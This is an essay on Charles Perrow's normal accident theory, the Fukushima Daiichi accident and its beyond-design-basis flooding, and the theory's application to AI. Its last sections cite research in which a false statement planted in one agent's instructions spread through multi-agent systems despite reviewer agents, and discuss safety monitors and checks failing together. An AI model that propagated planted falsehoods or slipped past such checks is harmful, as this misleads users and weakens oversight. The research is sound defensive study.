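# Charles Perrow's "Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents" and AI Failures Outside Tested Conditions

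## What happened at Fukushima Daiichi, and what does "beyond design basis" mean?

Charles Perrow was an American sociologist who studied why organisations that run dangerous technology have disasters. In November 2011, when he was an emeritus professor at Yale, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published his essay *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*. Perrow (2011) argued that no amount of regulation, design or training can rule out serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a failure in one part quickly reaches the next. He also argued that some systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are too dangerous to exist.

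Fukushima Daiichi was a nuclear power plant with six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, owned and run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup power. The operators could no longer cool the reactors, the fuel in three of them melted, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. It was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl in 1986, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

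### Choosing what a plant must survive

No plant can be built to survive everything, so engineers choose a set of conditions it must withstand safely, called the design basis, such as a maximum wave height or strength of shaking. A beyond-design-basis event is anything more severe, or a combination of failures that the set leaves out. In *Beyond design-basis accidents*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines these as accidents that are possible, but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The term therefore depends on a past judgment about likelihood, which can be wrong.

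Fukushima Daiichi got its permits between 1962 and 1972. TEPCO later explained that Japan had no tsunami guideline at the time, so the designers used the highest wave in the historical records. That wave measured 3.1 metres and reached a nearby port in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. According to James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), TEPCO put the seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres. In 2002 the company adopted a new calculation method and raised its estimate to 5.7 metres, higher than the pumps. The regulator neither reviewed the new figure nor updated the licence. TEPCO raised the estimate again in 2009, to 6.1 metres, and lifted the pump motors, but the IAEA found that it did nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators.

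| Metres above sea level | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Design-basis tsunami in the licence |
| 4 | Seawater pumps |
| 5.7 | TEPCO's revised design-basis tsunami, 2002 |
| 6.1 | TEPCO's estimate of 2009 |
| 10 | Ground under the main buildings of Units 1–4 |
| About 13 | The wave of 11 March 2011, just before landfall |
| 14–15 | Height that the water reached on much of the site |

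The 13-metre figure comes from a computer reconstruction, because the wave destroyed the plant's sea-level gauge. Small differences in ground level mattered a great deal. At Onagawa, another plant on the same coast, the wave was 13 metres high and the ground was at 13.8 metres, according to the American Nuclear Society, and all the running reactors shut down safely.

### How unlikely was the wave?

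Japanese researchers had found layers of sediment inland and concluded that massive tsunamis swept the region about once every thousand years. If the chance of such a tsunami is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one during a plant's 40-year life is about 4 per cent (1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 0.039).

The 4 per cent figure is rough because it treats every year as equally risky, rests on a handful of ancient deposits, and describes the region rather than the plant. The 2011 tsunami, for example, was only about 1 metre high at Iwaki, 40 kilometres south of the plant. Even so, 4 per cent is high for an event that can melt three reactors. According to Acton and Hibbs, international best practice is to protect plants against earthquakes and tsunamis expected once in 10,000 years, which have about a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring over 40 years. A thousand-year tsunami also falls well within the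 range that North American regulators now use for design-basis accidents. Liu (2025), in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, gives that range as once in 100 to once in 100,000 years per reactor. The 2011 tsunami was "beyond design basis" at Fukushima only because of where TEPCO and the regulator had set the limit.

A "100-year storm" has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, or about a one in three chance over 40 years. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'* notes that towns grow up behind levees built to stop such a storm because residents take the phrase to mean a century without floods.

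### The accident, step by step

The earthquake struck at 14:46 with a magnitude of 9.0. Sensors at the plant detected the shaking, and control rods slid into the three running reactors, Units 1, 2 and 3, and stopped the chain reactions. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for maintenance. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and the fuel eventually melts if that heat isn't removed. Most of the cooling equipment needed electricity, and the earthquake had cut off all power from the grid. The emergency diesel generators started as designed and powered the plant for most of an hour.

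The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls held it back. The second came some ten minutes later and went over them. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, which carried heat from the reactors to the ocean and also cooled most of the diesel generators. It then flooded the buildings, soaking generators, switchgear (the panels that route power to equipment) and, in Units 1, 2 and 4, the batteries, which were the last backup. Within about 15 minutes the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in their reactors. The plant's designers had provided for eight hours on batteries alone, but nobody had written a procedure for losing the batteries as well.

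The IAEA counted thirteen generators, three of which were air-cooled and did not need the seawater pumps. One of these, at Unit 6, kept running. The other two seem to have come through the flood undamaged, but their switchgear was in a basement that filled with water. Early accounts got this slightly wrong. Acton and Hibbs reported that eleven of the twelve generators in service failed because they had lost their cooling water.

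Unit 1 failed first. It had an isolation condenser, a system that cools the reactor by passing its steam through tanks of cold water. After the earthquake, the condenser cooled the reactor so fast that the operators were turning it on and off, as their procedures required, and it happened to be off when the tsunami hit. Other valves, which are designed to close when control power fails, then seem to have cut it off from the reactor. With no working indicators, the operators did not try to restart it for about three hours, and their attempts failed. The IAEA estimates that the fuel was damaged four to five hours after the tsunami, and that the molten core broke through the bottom of the reactor vessel about two hours later. In 2012 it was still unclear whether the core had broken through, and Acton and Hibbs cited simulations in which the fuel stayed inside the vessel.

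Pumps that ran on the reactors' own steam cooled Units 2 and 3 for a time. Unit 2's was supposed to last at least four hours and ran for about 68. Unit 3 had two such systems, which ran for about 34 hours in total. The crews had fire engines ready to take over, but a fire engine cannot force water into a reactor at full pressure. To lower the pressure, the operators had to open relief valves, which also needed electricity. At Unit 3, workers collected batteries from cars to power them. In both reactors the water went in too late to stop the fuel from melting, which began about 43 hours after the tsunami in Unit 3 and about 76 hours after it in Unit 2.

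Overheated fuel cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen. The gas leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March and at Unit 3 on 14 March. The first explosion destroyed a seawater hose and a power cable that crews had connected only minutes before. The second cut off the seawater supply again and disabled Unit 2's pressure vent. On 15 March, hydrogen that had drifted in from Unit 3 through a shared ventilation system blew up the Unit 4 building, although Unit 4's reactor held no fuel.

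Investigators have disagreed about whether the earthquake did serious damage before the tsunami arrived. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares the four main Japanese inquiries. Three blamed the tsunami, while the parliamentary commission held that the earthquake may already have damaged Unit 1. High radiation kept inspectors from reaching the equipment that would settle the question. The IAEA later found no sign that the shaking caused notable damage to safety equipment, and the generators started when they should have and ran until the flood, so the tsunami is the much more likely cause.

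### Why a dozen generators gave so little protection

Suppose each generator has a one in ten chance of failing when needed, an invented and pessimistic figure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twelve generators fail is 0.1 to the twelfth power, or one in a trillion. Now add a flood that would disable all twelve and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The yearly chance of losing all twelve is then at least one in a thousand, and neither more reliable generators nor a thirteenth in the same basement would bring the risk below that.

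Engineers call this a common-mode failure, the loss of several supposedly separate parts or safeguards through one shared cause. TEPCO had studied accident probabilities since the early 1990s, but the IAEA found that its studies left out the failure of many systems at once through flooding. The generator that survived at Unit 6 did so because it was different from the rest. It was air-cooled, and it stood with its switchgear in a separate building on higher ground. Crews also ran its power to Unit 5, and both reactors stayed intact.

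The same trouble ran through the plant's wider safety scheme, defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. The IAEA distinguishes five:

1. sound design and construction, which keep the plant running normally;
2. systems that catch a deviation before it becomes an accident;
3. safety systems that control the accidents in the design basis;
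4. measures against severe accidents that go beyond it, above all to keep radioactive material contained;
5. emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation.

The flood hit the first three layers at the same time. The fourth should have taken over, but it relied on gauges, valves and control power that the same water had knocked out. All four layers were vulnerable to flooding at basement level. The IAEA concluded that the concept of defence in depth is still sound, provided that the layers are independent of one another.

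### Other plants that met more than their design basis

Fukushima was not the first plant to exceed its design basis, or even the last that year. Acton and Hibbs list four other cases:

- **Blayais, France, December 1999.** A storm surge flooded parts of two units and cut some of their power.
- **Madras, India, December 2004.** The Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the plant's seawater pumps.
- **Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan, July 2007.** An earthquake shook this TEPCO plant harder than its design basis allowed for. It also broke an underground fire-fighting pipe, which flooded one reactor building.
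- **North Anna, United States, August 2011.** An earthquake slightly exceeded the design basis.

In all four cases, every operating unit reached a safe, cold shutdown. Acton and Hibbs infer that plants probably have enough spare margin to survive most beyond-design-basis events. Four cases are few, and only one involved a tsunami, but Fukushima Daiichi lends the inference some support. The earthquake of 11 March also exceeded the plant's design basis, and the reactors survived it because Japanese engineers had built in generous margins against shaking. They had no comparable margin against flooding, where a small shortfall can also matter more. A building that can withstand a given level of shaking can often withstand somewhat more, but a generator that stays dry at one water level can fail if the water rises slightly higher. Safety engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where going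 slightly past the design basis causes a sudden, large failure.

### What regulators changed

Before 2011, the Japanese government asked plant owners to prepare for severe accidents but did not require it. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, took over in September 2012 and made this preparation compulsory in its 2013 rules. The rules emphasize preventing a single cause from disabling every safety function at once, and they require owners to reassess their plants regularly.

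An NRC task force saw no imminent danger at American plants, but it recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the commission ordered every plant in March 2012 to show that it could keep its fuel cool and its containment intact indefinitely without its installed alternating-current power. This kind of planning starts from the function a plant might lose, so it does not depend on predicting which disaster will occur. Plant owners began to stock portable cooling equipment at regional depots, where it might escape an earthquake or flood that hit the plant. "We don't know what the next rare phenomenon will be," the MIT nuclear engineer Andrew Kadak said in MIT Technology Review's *What We Learned About Nuclear Safety from Fukushima*, but he expected that the plants would be able to get water to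 the core.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists was less confident. American plants had bought emergency equipment after the attacks of September 2001, and Lyman pointed to NRC audits showing that much of it was commercial grade and might not work in a real disaster. But an American safety expert told Acton and Hibbs that those same upgrades might have saved the reactors at Fukushima. No plant has yet had to use the equipment in an accident of that size.

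The commissioners voted three to two in January 2019 to make the orders a permanent rule, as Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reported. Most of the work was complete by then, and the NRC estimated the extra cost at about $110,000 per site.

Regulators now classify some accidents beyond the design basis as "design extension conditions". Designers must analyse and provide for these accidents, though they may use more relaxed criteria than for the design basis itself. Liu cautions that this is not enough for events that nobody foresaw, which still need their own strategies.

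## Why did Perrow call such accidents inevitable, and was this one?

In his November 2011 essay, Perrow gave two reasons to expect more disasters like Fukushima. First, ordinary failures by companies and governments keep happening, such as ignoring a warning, even though known good practice would have prevented them. Second, some systems would have serious accidents even if everyone followed good practice, an idea he called normal accident theory. He described his list of ordinary failures as "independent of normal accident theory". Better companies and regulators could in principle prevent ordinary failures, but Perrow thought that no amount of care would prevent every normal accident.

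### Why ordinary failures persist

Perrow's essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists opens by calling the disaster commonplace, "prosaic, even". In every industry, parts break, operators make mistakes and unexpected things happen in the surroundings. Companies often save money by putting little effort into safety, so governments regulate them, and society also relies on warnings and emergency services. Perrow complained that all these safeguards keep failing. Companies resist regulation and win over their regulators, warnings are vague or people ignore them, and the response to a disaster is often inept.

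One of the essay's cases is a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia. In December 1984 a gas leak at the company's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Despite this clear warning, a toxic leak at the West Virginia plant sent more than 100 people to hospital eight months later.

Three weeks after the accident, Perrow (2011) wrote in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* that the Fukushima reactors' General Electric design had a thinner, smaller containment shell than its main rival, which made it cheaper to build. In the 1970s a senior American regulator agreed with critics that the design was more dangerous, but said banning it "could well be the end of nuclear power" because the industry had already adopted it so widely. Perrow conceded that nobody yet knew whether the weaker shell had played an important part at Fukushima.

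The same article lists warnings that went unheeded. A member of Japan's parliament raised the plant's tsunami protection with TEPCO at least 20 times in 2003. A seismologist resigned from a nuclear safety board in 2006 because it paid too little attention to earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow attributed much of this to incentives. A nuclear plant can take ten years to build and then run for 40 to 60, but managers, at least in the United States, have to please shareholders every quarter. State ownership, as in France and Sweden, seemed to him to work better, though it was no guarantee.

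### Normal accident theory

Perrow's theory began with Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that had a partial meltdown in 1979. He wrote a position paper on the accident and developed the idea in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed, while cooling water kept pouring out. Other instruments led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

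None of these faults was dramatic. They did so much damage because the plant was interactively complex, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways that nobody had planned and the operators could not readily see. The plant was also tightly coupled, so the operators had little time to work out what was going on before the fuel overheated. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defined a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly because of the system's complexity and set off a cascade because of its tight coupling. "Normal" refers to the nature of the system rather than to how often such accidents happen, and Perrow called them rare.

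Perrow objected to backup equipment as a remedy because each addition gives the system more parts that can interact, and may encourage people to take more risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues agree on this point in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), citing the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The joints in its booster rockets had a primary and a backup rubber seal. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup, but when the primary seal failed, it caused the backup to fail too.

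The same engineers think Perrow was wrong to conclude from the limits of backups that accidents are inevitable. They argue that backups are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove a hazard instead, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a safer one, and this may make the system simpler.

### Concentration, worst cases and modules

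If nobody can prevent every accident, it makes sense to limit how much damage one accident can do. In the Bulletin essay, Perrow warned against "high concentrations of energy, economic power, and political power". Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors shared one site, and TEPCO planned two more. A single power failure could threaten all of them, and radiation from one could drive workers away from the rest. The accident supported his warning, because the explosion at Unit 1 set back the work at Unit 2. Perrow thought that spreading the reactors out would have cost only slightly more, although he gave no figure.

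Perrow also worried about concentrated economic power, because a government that depends heavily on one industry will struggle to discipline it, and ordinary failures then go uncorrected. TEPCO owned almost a third of Japan's generating capacity, and nuclear plants supplied about a third of the country's electricity.

Perrow also wanted planners to consider the worst that could happen, even when it seemed very unlikely. He called this "possibilistic" thinking, a term he took from the sociologist Lee Clarke, and contrasted it with the usual "probabilistic" approach, which weighs each event by its likelihood. A possibilistic planner asks what would happen if the sea reached the generators, and protects them because protection is cheap. Perrow quoted Tsuneo Futami, who ran the plant in the late 1990s and said of tsunamis that "there was no precedent".

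Fukushima does not support this idea well. Perrow accepted that the chance of a tsunami seriously damaging the plant had been "extremely small", but the sediment record implied about a 4 per cent chance of a massive tsunami in the region over a plant's life. Futami was also wrong about precedent. Acton and Hibbs cite a list of twelve tsunamis over 10 metres in and around Japan since 1498, six of them over 20 metres. They also found that Japanese rules did not require owners to calculate the probability of severe external events, while regulators in several other countries used such calculations. Ordinary probabilistic methods, properly applied, would have shown the danger.

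Worst-case thinking is more useful where no such record exists. Even then, planners can always imagine a wave higher than any wall, so they still have to choose which cases to pay to protect against, and they probably can't do that without some estimate of how likely each case is.

Perrow preferred systems designed as networks of modules, parts separate enough that one can fail without bringing down the others. Engineers can also test each module on its own. His example was the American textile industry of the 19th century. New England's huge, integrated mills were efficient and profitable but vulnerable to slumps, fires and floods. The industry around Philadelphia was about the same size but consisted of small firms, and when one closed, its workers moved to another nearby. Both industries declined at the end of the century because of foreign competition and cheaper labour in the American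 South. Modules contain the failure of one part, but they do not necessarily protect against a shock that hits every part at once.

Perrow wanted society to abandon only those systems that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody could break into modules or decentralise. He counted existing nuclear plants among them. Leveson and colleagues reply that engineers choose how tightly to couple a plant, and that two nuclear reactors need not share weaknesses. They suspect that Perrow generalised from the United States, where one basic design had prevailed. If they are right, his argument applies only to particular reactor designs, and a better design could avoid the problem.

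### Could TEPCO have prevented the accident?

TEPCO had its own evidence of the danger. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, company engineers presented a simulation in 2006 of a larger tsunami than the plant was designed to withstand, and senior officials dismissed it as "academic". In 2008 TEPCO ran another simulation, this time of a repeat of an earthquake from the year 869. The preliminary results reportedly showed that a 9-metre tsunami could run up the slope to more than 15 metres, about as high as the water reached in 2011.

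TEPCO later said it had doubted the 2008 results and meant to study them further with the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Acton and Hibbs found no sign that it carried out this study. TEPCO did not tell the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, about the results until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. A month earlier, the agency had allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years without re-examining its protection against tsunamis.

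Modest precautions limited the damage at Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles further south. Its owner had built a wall around two pits that held seawater pumps and had begun to seal the gaps where pipes entered. Workers had sealed only one pit when the tsunami came. Water got into the other pit and disabled a pump, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the other two generators. Acton and Hibbs conclude that without these upgrades the plant would almost certainly have lost all three.

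Such work was affordable. After the flood at Blayais in 1999, France required all nineteen of its nuclear stations to reassess their flood protection and waterproof their emergency equipment, which cost €110 million over seven years, or about €6 million per station. Fukushima's reactor design also did not require emergency power to be kept in a basement. The Chinshan plant in Taiwan, whose reactors had essentially the same design as Fukushima's Units 2 and 3, was built 12 metres above sea level, with backup gas turbines at 22 metres and water reservoirs at 62.

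The accident was harder to foresee than it looks in hindsight. In January 2011 a government research body put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off the Miyagi coast within thirty years at 99 per cent. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released roughly 180 times as much energy. Acton and Hibbs therefore say only that better practice "might" have predicted a tsunami on that scale. But TEPCO did not need an exact forecast to move its generators uphill or make their rooms watertight. There is a strong case that the accident was preventable, and it rests mostly on these simple measures.

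Three of the four main Japanese inquiries found the accident preventable, and TEPCO, which had called the tsunami unforeseeable, withdrew much of its defence in late 2012 and early 2013. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, chair of the parliamentary inquiry (NAIIC), wrote in its report that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". As quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, a post on a legal research site, the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traced the root causes to organisations and regulation, not the competence of any individual. It also thought Tokai-2 and Onagawa had escaped by "lucky coincidence". The timing was lucky at Tokai-2, at least, because the work there was only half done.

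### Which of Perrow's arguments survives?

In December 2012, Perrow wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident. Readers could easily conclude otherwise about Fukushima from the summary of his November 2011 essay, where he wrote that normal accidents would inevitably cause "the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster seen at" Fukushima. By December 2012, TEPCO had admitted that it had ignored warnings, evaded regulations, trained its workers badly and failed to prepare for emergencies. Perrow wrote that "they did not play safe" and that complexity and coupling had aided the accident but not caused it.

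In 1984 Perrow predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. He later conceded that the forecast came true for reasons other than those in his theory of normal accidents.

Fukushima supports Perrow's argument about ordinary failures. The Diet commission described captured regulators and unheeded warnings, which closely matches his list. The accident also supports his point about concentration, because damage spread from reactor to reactor. Complexity made the accident worse once it had begun. Hydrogen from Unit 3 destroyed the building of Unit 4, which few people would have expected.

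Fukushima gives much less support to the claim that some systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort", since TEPCO did not make the effort. Perrow could still defend abolition by arguing that if companies and regulators will predictably neglect safety, a plant that is safe only when run carefully is dangerous in practice. But that argument depends on how institutions behave, and the French response to Blayais suggests that some of them learn.

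Even Three Mile Island, Perrow's model case, may not have been a normal accident. Acton and Hibbs attribute it to poor operator training and flaws in the reactor's design, and call it preventable. If they are right, none of the three severe accidents at civilian nuclear plants is a clear normal accident. Perrow's defenders can answer that investigators will always find some change in training or design that would have prevented an accident. His theory concerns what people could have known beforehand, which is hard to judge fairly afterwards.

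### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that had avoided disaster, such as American air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. They called these high-reliability organisations because they run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They credited this record to technical skill, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from small problems. They also thought front-line workers must be free to improvise, and even to get around a foolish rule in a crisis. If such practices prevent the accidents Perrow described, those accidents are not inevitable.

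In his 2011 essay, Perrow included "mindfulness", which these researchers prize, among the ways to prevent more accidents, but he denied that it could prevent all of them.

Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is a bad test of the theory because it is not tightly coupled. Its designers split the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers also had slack, since the researchers observed them in peacetime, when a crew can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. These organisations may owe much of their safety to a design Perrow would have approved of.

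The evidence has not settled the dispute, partly because each side can explain almost any fact. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, collected alarming near misses with nuclear weapons. A follower of Perrow can say luck kept them from becoming disasters, while an admirer of reliable organisations can credit robust defences. Leveson and colleagues found no systematic way to decide which side is right.

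Perrow's classification of industries makes the problem worse. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation, and airliners rarely crash. He rated manufacturing and mining much lower, but oil refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* he admitted that he might have judged some industries partly by their accident rates, which he called a "possible circularity". If a low accident rate counts as evidence that a system is loosely coupled, no accident record can contradict the theory.

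Perrow proposed testing the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts. Leveson and colleagues want researchers to measure coupling and complexity directly in each design, without regard to its accident record. Normal accident theory would then make predictions that could be proved wrong. Until someone does this on a large scale, the theory is better at explaining how an accident can happen than at forecasting which industries will have one.

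### How inevitable is "inevitable"?

Any event with a constant chance of happening each year, however small, will almost certainly happen eventually. Major nuclear accidents are inevitable in that sense, but so are large asteroid impacts. A more useful question is how soon they are likely to happen.

Acton and Hibbs calculated in 2012, based on Chernobyl and Fukushima, that there had been about one major release of radiation for every 7,500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the 415 reactors the IAEA counted in operation in January 2026 would together have a major release every 18 years on average (7,500 ÷ 415). If releases occur independently, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−4,150/7,500), or about 42 per cent. If the 23 reactors in suspended operation all restarted, the figures would be 17 years and 44 per cent.

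The record has improved since 2012 because reactors have kept running without a third major release. Two releases in the IAEA's total of 20,551 reactor-years is about one per 10,300 reactor-years. An expert group that advises the IAEA believes that plants following best practice should have a release rate about one-fifteenth of the 2012 figure.

| Assumed rate of major releases | Average gap with 415 reactors | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 40 years | Chance in 100 years |
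|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 7,500 reactor-years (record to 2012) | 18 years | 42% | 89% | Over 99% |
| One per 10,300 reactor-years (record to January 2026) | 25 years | 33% | 80% | 98% |
| One per 112,500 reactor-years (best practice) | 271 years | 4% | 14% | 31% |

"Inevitable" fairly describes the top two rows, at least over a century. In the bottom row a major release is still quite possible, but most people would not call it inevitable. Calling such accidents inevitable obscures how much regulators and engineers could achieve by reducing the chance of one in a decade from 42 per cent to 4 per cent. However, the bottom row is a target, and nobody has yet run enough reactors for long enough to confirm that it can be met.

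The other rows are uncertain too, because they rest on only two events. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from two releases in 20,551 reactor-years, runs from one release per 2,800 reactor-years to one per 85,000. With today's reactors, that is between one every 7 years and one every two centuries. Perrow had made a similar point against General Electric, which cited 40 years of successful operation as proof that its containment was sound. He quoted John Downer, then at Stanford, who considered the record of nuclear plants too small to be statistically meaningful.

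The same objection limits what anyone can say about how often normal accidents happen. Perrow ultimately attributed both major releases to ordinary failures, which leaves no normal accident with a major release in more than 20,000 reactor-years. Even if the true rate were one per 6,900 reactor-years, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. A rate a hundred times lower would also fit the record.

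## Are AI systems prone to the accidents Perrow described?

AI researchers have applied Perrow's theory to their own field since at least 2018. They cite his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* or its 1999 edition, and none of them appears to have cited the 2011 essay. Papers that also mention Fukushima use other sources for it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the book and a report on what American plants should learn from the accident, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the book and the Japanese parliamentary commission. The difference matters because the essay begins with accidents that careful people can prevent, while the book is chiefly about accidents that happen despite their care.

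### Maas's argument

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued in four steps that many AI systems are prone to normal accidents.

He started with the opacity of neural networks. Nobody can prove in advance how one will behave, or test it in every situation it might meet. When it fails, the operators may be unable to tell whether the cause is a sensor, the training data, a hostile input or a virus. They may also fail to recognise near misses, so they can't learn from them as other industries do.

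Many AI systems are also fast and tightly coupled. A program that trades shares or defends a computer network can act before anyone has time to stop it. Maas doubted that more safeguards would solve this, for the same reasons Perrow distrusted backups. Monitors, fail-safes and tripwires can fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody planned. In the 2003 Iraq war, semi-autonomous Patriot air defences shot down friendly aircraft. Human crews were nominally in control, but people in that role can approve a system's requests out of habit, even when the requests are wrong.

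The third step is that the people in charge have goals besides safety. A developer close to a deadline may not report an odd result, and a company may hide an incident for fear of revealing how its system works. Finally, competition makes all of this worse, above all in war, where data are unreliable, opponents try to deceive each other's systems, and the faster side has the advantage. Maas feared a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate a conflict that nobody intended, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

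He allowed two exceptions, neither of which holds on a battlefield. The first is AI decisions that take effect slowly because people have to act on them. A court that uses an algorithm to advise on sentencing, for example, has time in principle to catch a mistake. The second is fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe, so rivals have a reason to share what they learn.

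Only the first two steps belong to normal accident theory. A hidden anomaly or a rushed release is an ordinary failure. Maas concluded that many AI applications may be even more susceptible to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, but he inferred this from their features and had no accident record to test it against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment to explain which interactions would cause the trouble.

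### Complex, but loosely coupled in 2023

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged the AI of their time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected such connections to become more common. They also saw complexity growing. Older translation programs worked in stages, and engineers could check the output of each one. A single neural network now does the whole job without those intermediate outputs, a change Perrow would have disliked because he favoured modular designs.

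They added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two dimensions. Very few organisations can build a reactor, but anyone can download an AI model and run it on an ordinary computer. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, repeat an old reply to Perrow, that an inevitable accident is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait is much longer than the system's life. That reply is less reassuring for widely copied software. The world's power reactors have so far accumulated 20,551 years of operation. A million copies of a program running continuously would match that in about a week, though most failures of a single copy would do far less harm than a meltdown.

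Bianchi and colleagues used "incompleteness" to mean that a model learns from only part of the world and works only up to a certain accuracy. They asked whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time. But normal accident theory is about surprising combinations of failures, and a wrong answer from a model that is often wrong is a component failure. Incompleteness matters to the theory because it causes more small failures that could combine.

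They wrote that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but he blamed the accident on bad management, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) correctly reports.

### Agents that pass work to one another

Since then, developers have begun to connect models. An AI agent is a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, and uses the result to plan the next one. In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another's input, which is the coupling that Bianchi and colleagues thought was still rare.

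*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested how far an error can spread in such systems. The researchers planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of the six software frameworks they tried, every agent did, even in some where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. This was a severe test, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions.

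Tight coupling is still far from universal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report to the Australian government, and found that few had deliberately built systems of cooperating agents by mid-2026. The main exception was programming, where a lead agent assigns subtasks to others. Agents that deal with customers often work one at a time, each passing the full context to the next. The 2023 judgment therefore still roughly holds for many companies, though no longer for the systems that write their software.

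### One wrong number, with and without a check

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a chain of four agents that reports on company accounts. The first agent takes figures from Boeing's filings and gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates that costs rose 8.3 per cent in a year. The third writes that Boeing faced rising costs because of supply-chain disruption. The fourth reviews the text without seeing the filings, finds it consistent and approves it. A rise of 8.3 per cent to $71.2 billion implies a figure of about $65.7 billion for the previous year, so costs had really fallen by about 4 per cent.

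With a confirmation step after the first agent, a program compares the figure with the filing, finds the mismatch and sends on a correction before the second agent starts work. This loosens the coupling, because an error has to pass a check before it can affect anything else. The check also comes at the best time, while the error is still a single number that a program can look up.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in 140 tasks of this kind and compared three arrangements:

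| Where the checks were | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors | Quality score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent only | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After every agent | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The comparison somewhat understates the value of the final check, which could flag an error but not correct it. The checks also matched numbers against reference figures automatically, which works much better for accounts than for legal or medical advice. Even so, the gap is large, and most of the gain came from the first check.

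The first check caught 75.4 per cent of the errors, and the other two raised the total to only 76.9 per cent. If the three had failed independently, they would have caught about 89 per cent (1 − 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). All three used the same method, so they tended to miss the same errors, much as generators in the same basement flood together. The checks also caused a small problem, as Perrow and Maas would have expected. In about a third of the cases where a check removed a wrong figure, the next agent failed to put in the right one, leaving a gap in the report.

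Bianchi and colleagues had proposed a human version of this remedy: if engineers connect a language model to a car's brakes and steering, a screen should ask the user to confirm each operation. But Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of approval requests start approving them by reflex. A confirmation step helps only when the person or program checking has enough time and an independent source to check against.

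### Are these normal accidents?

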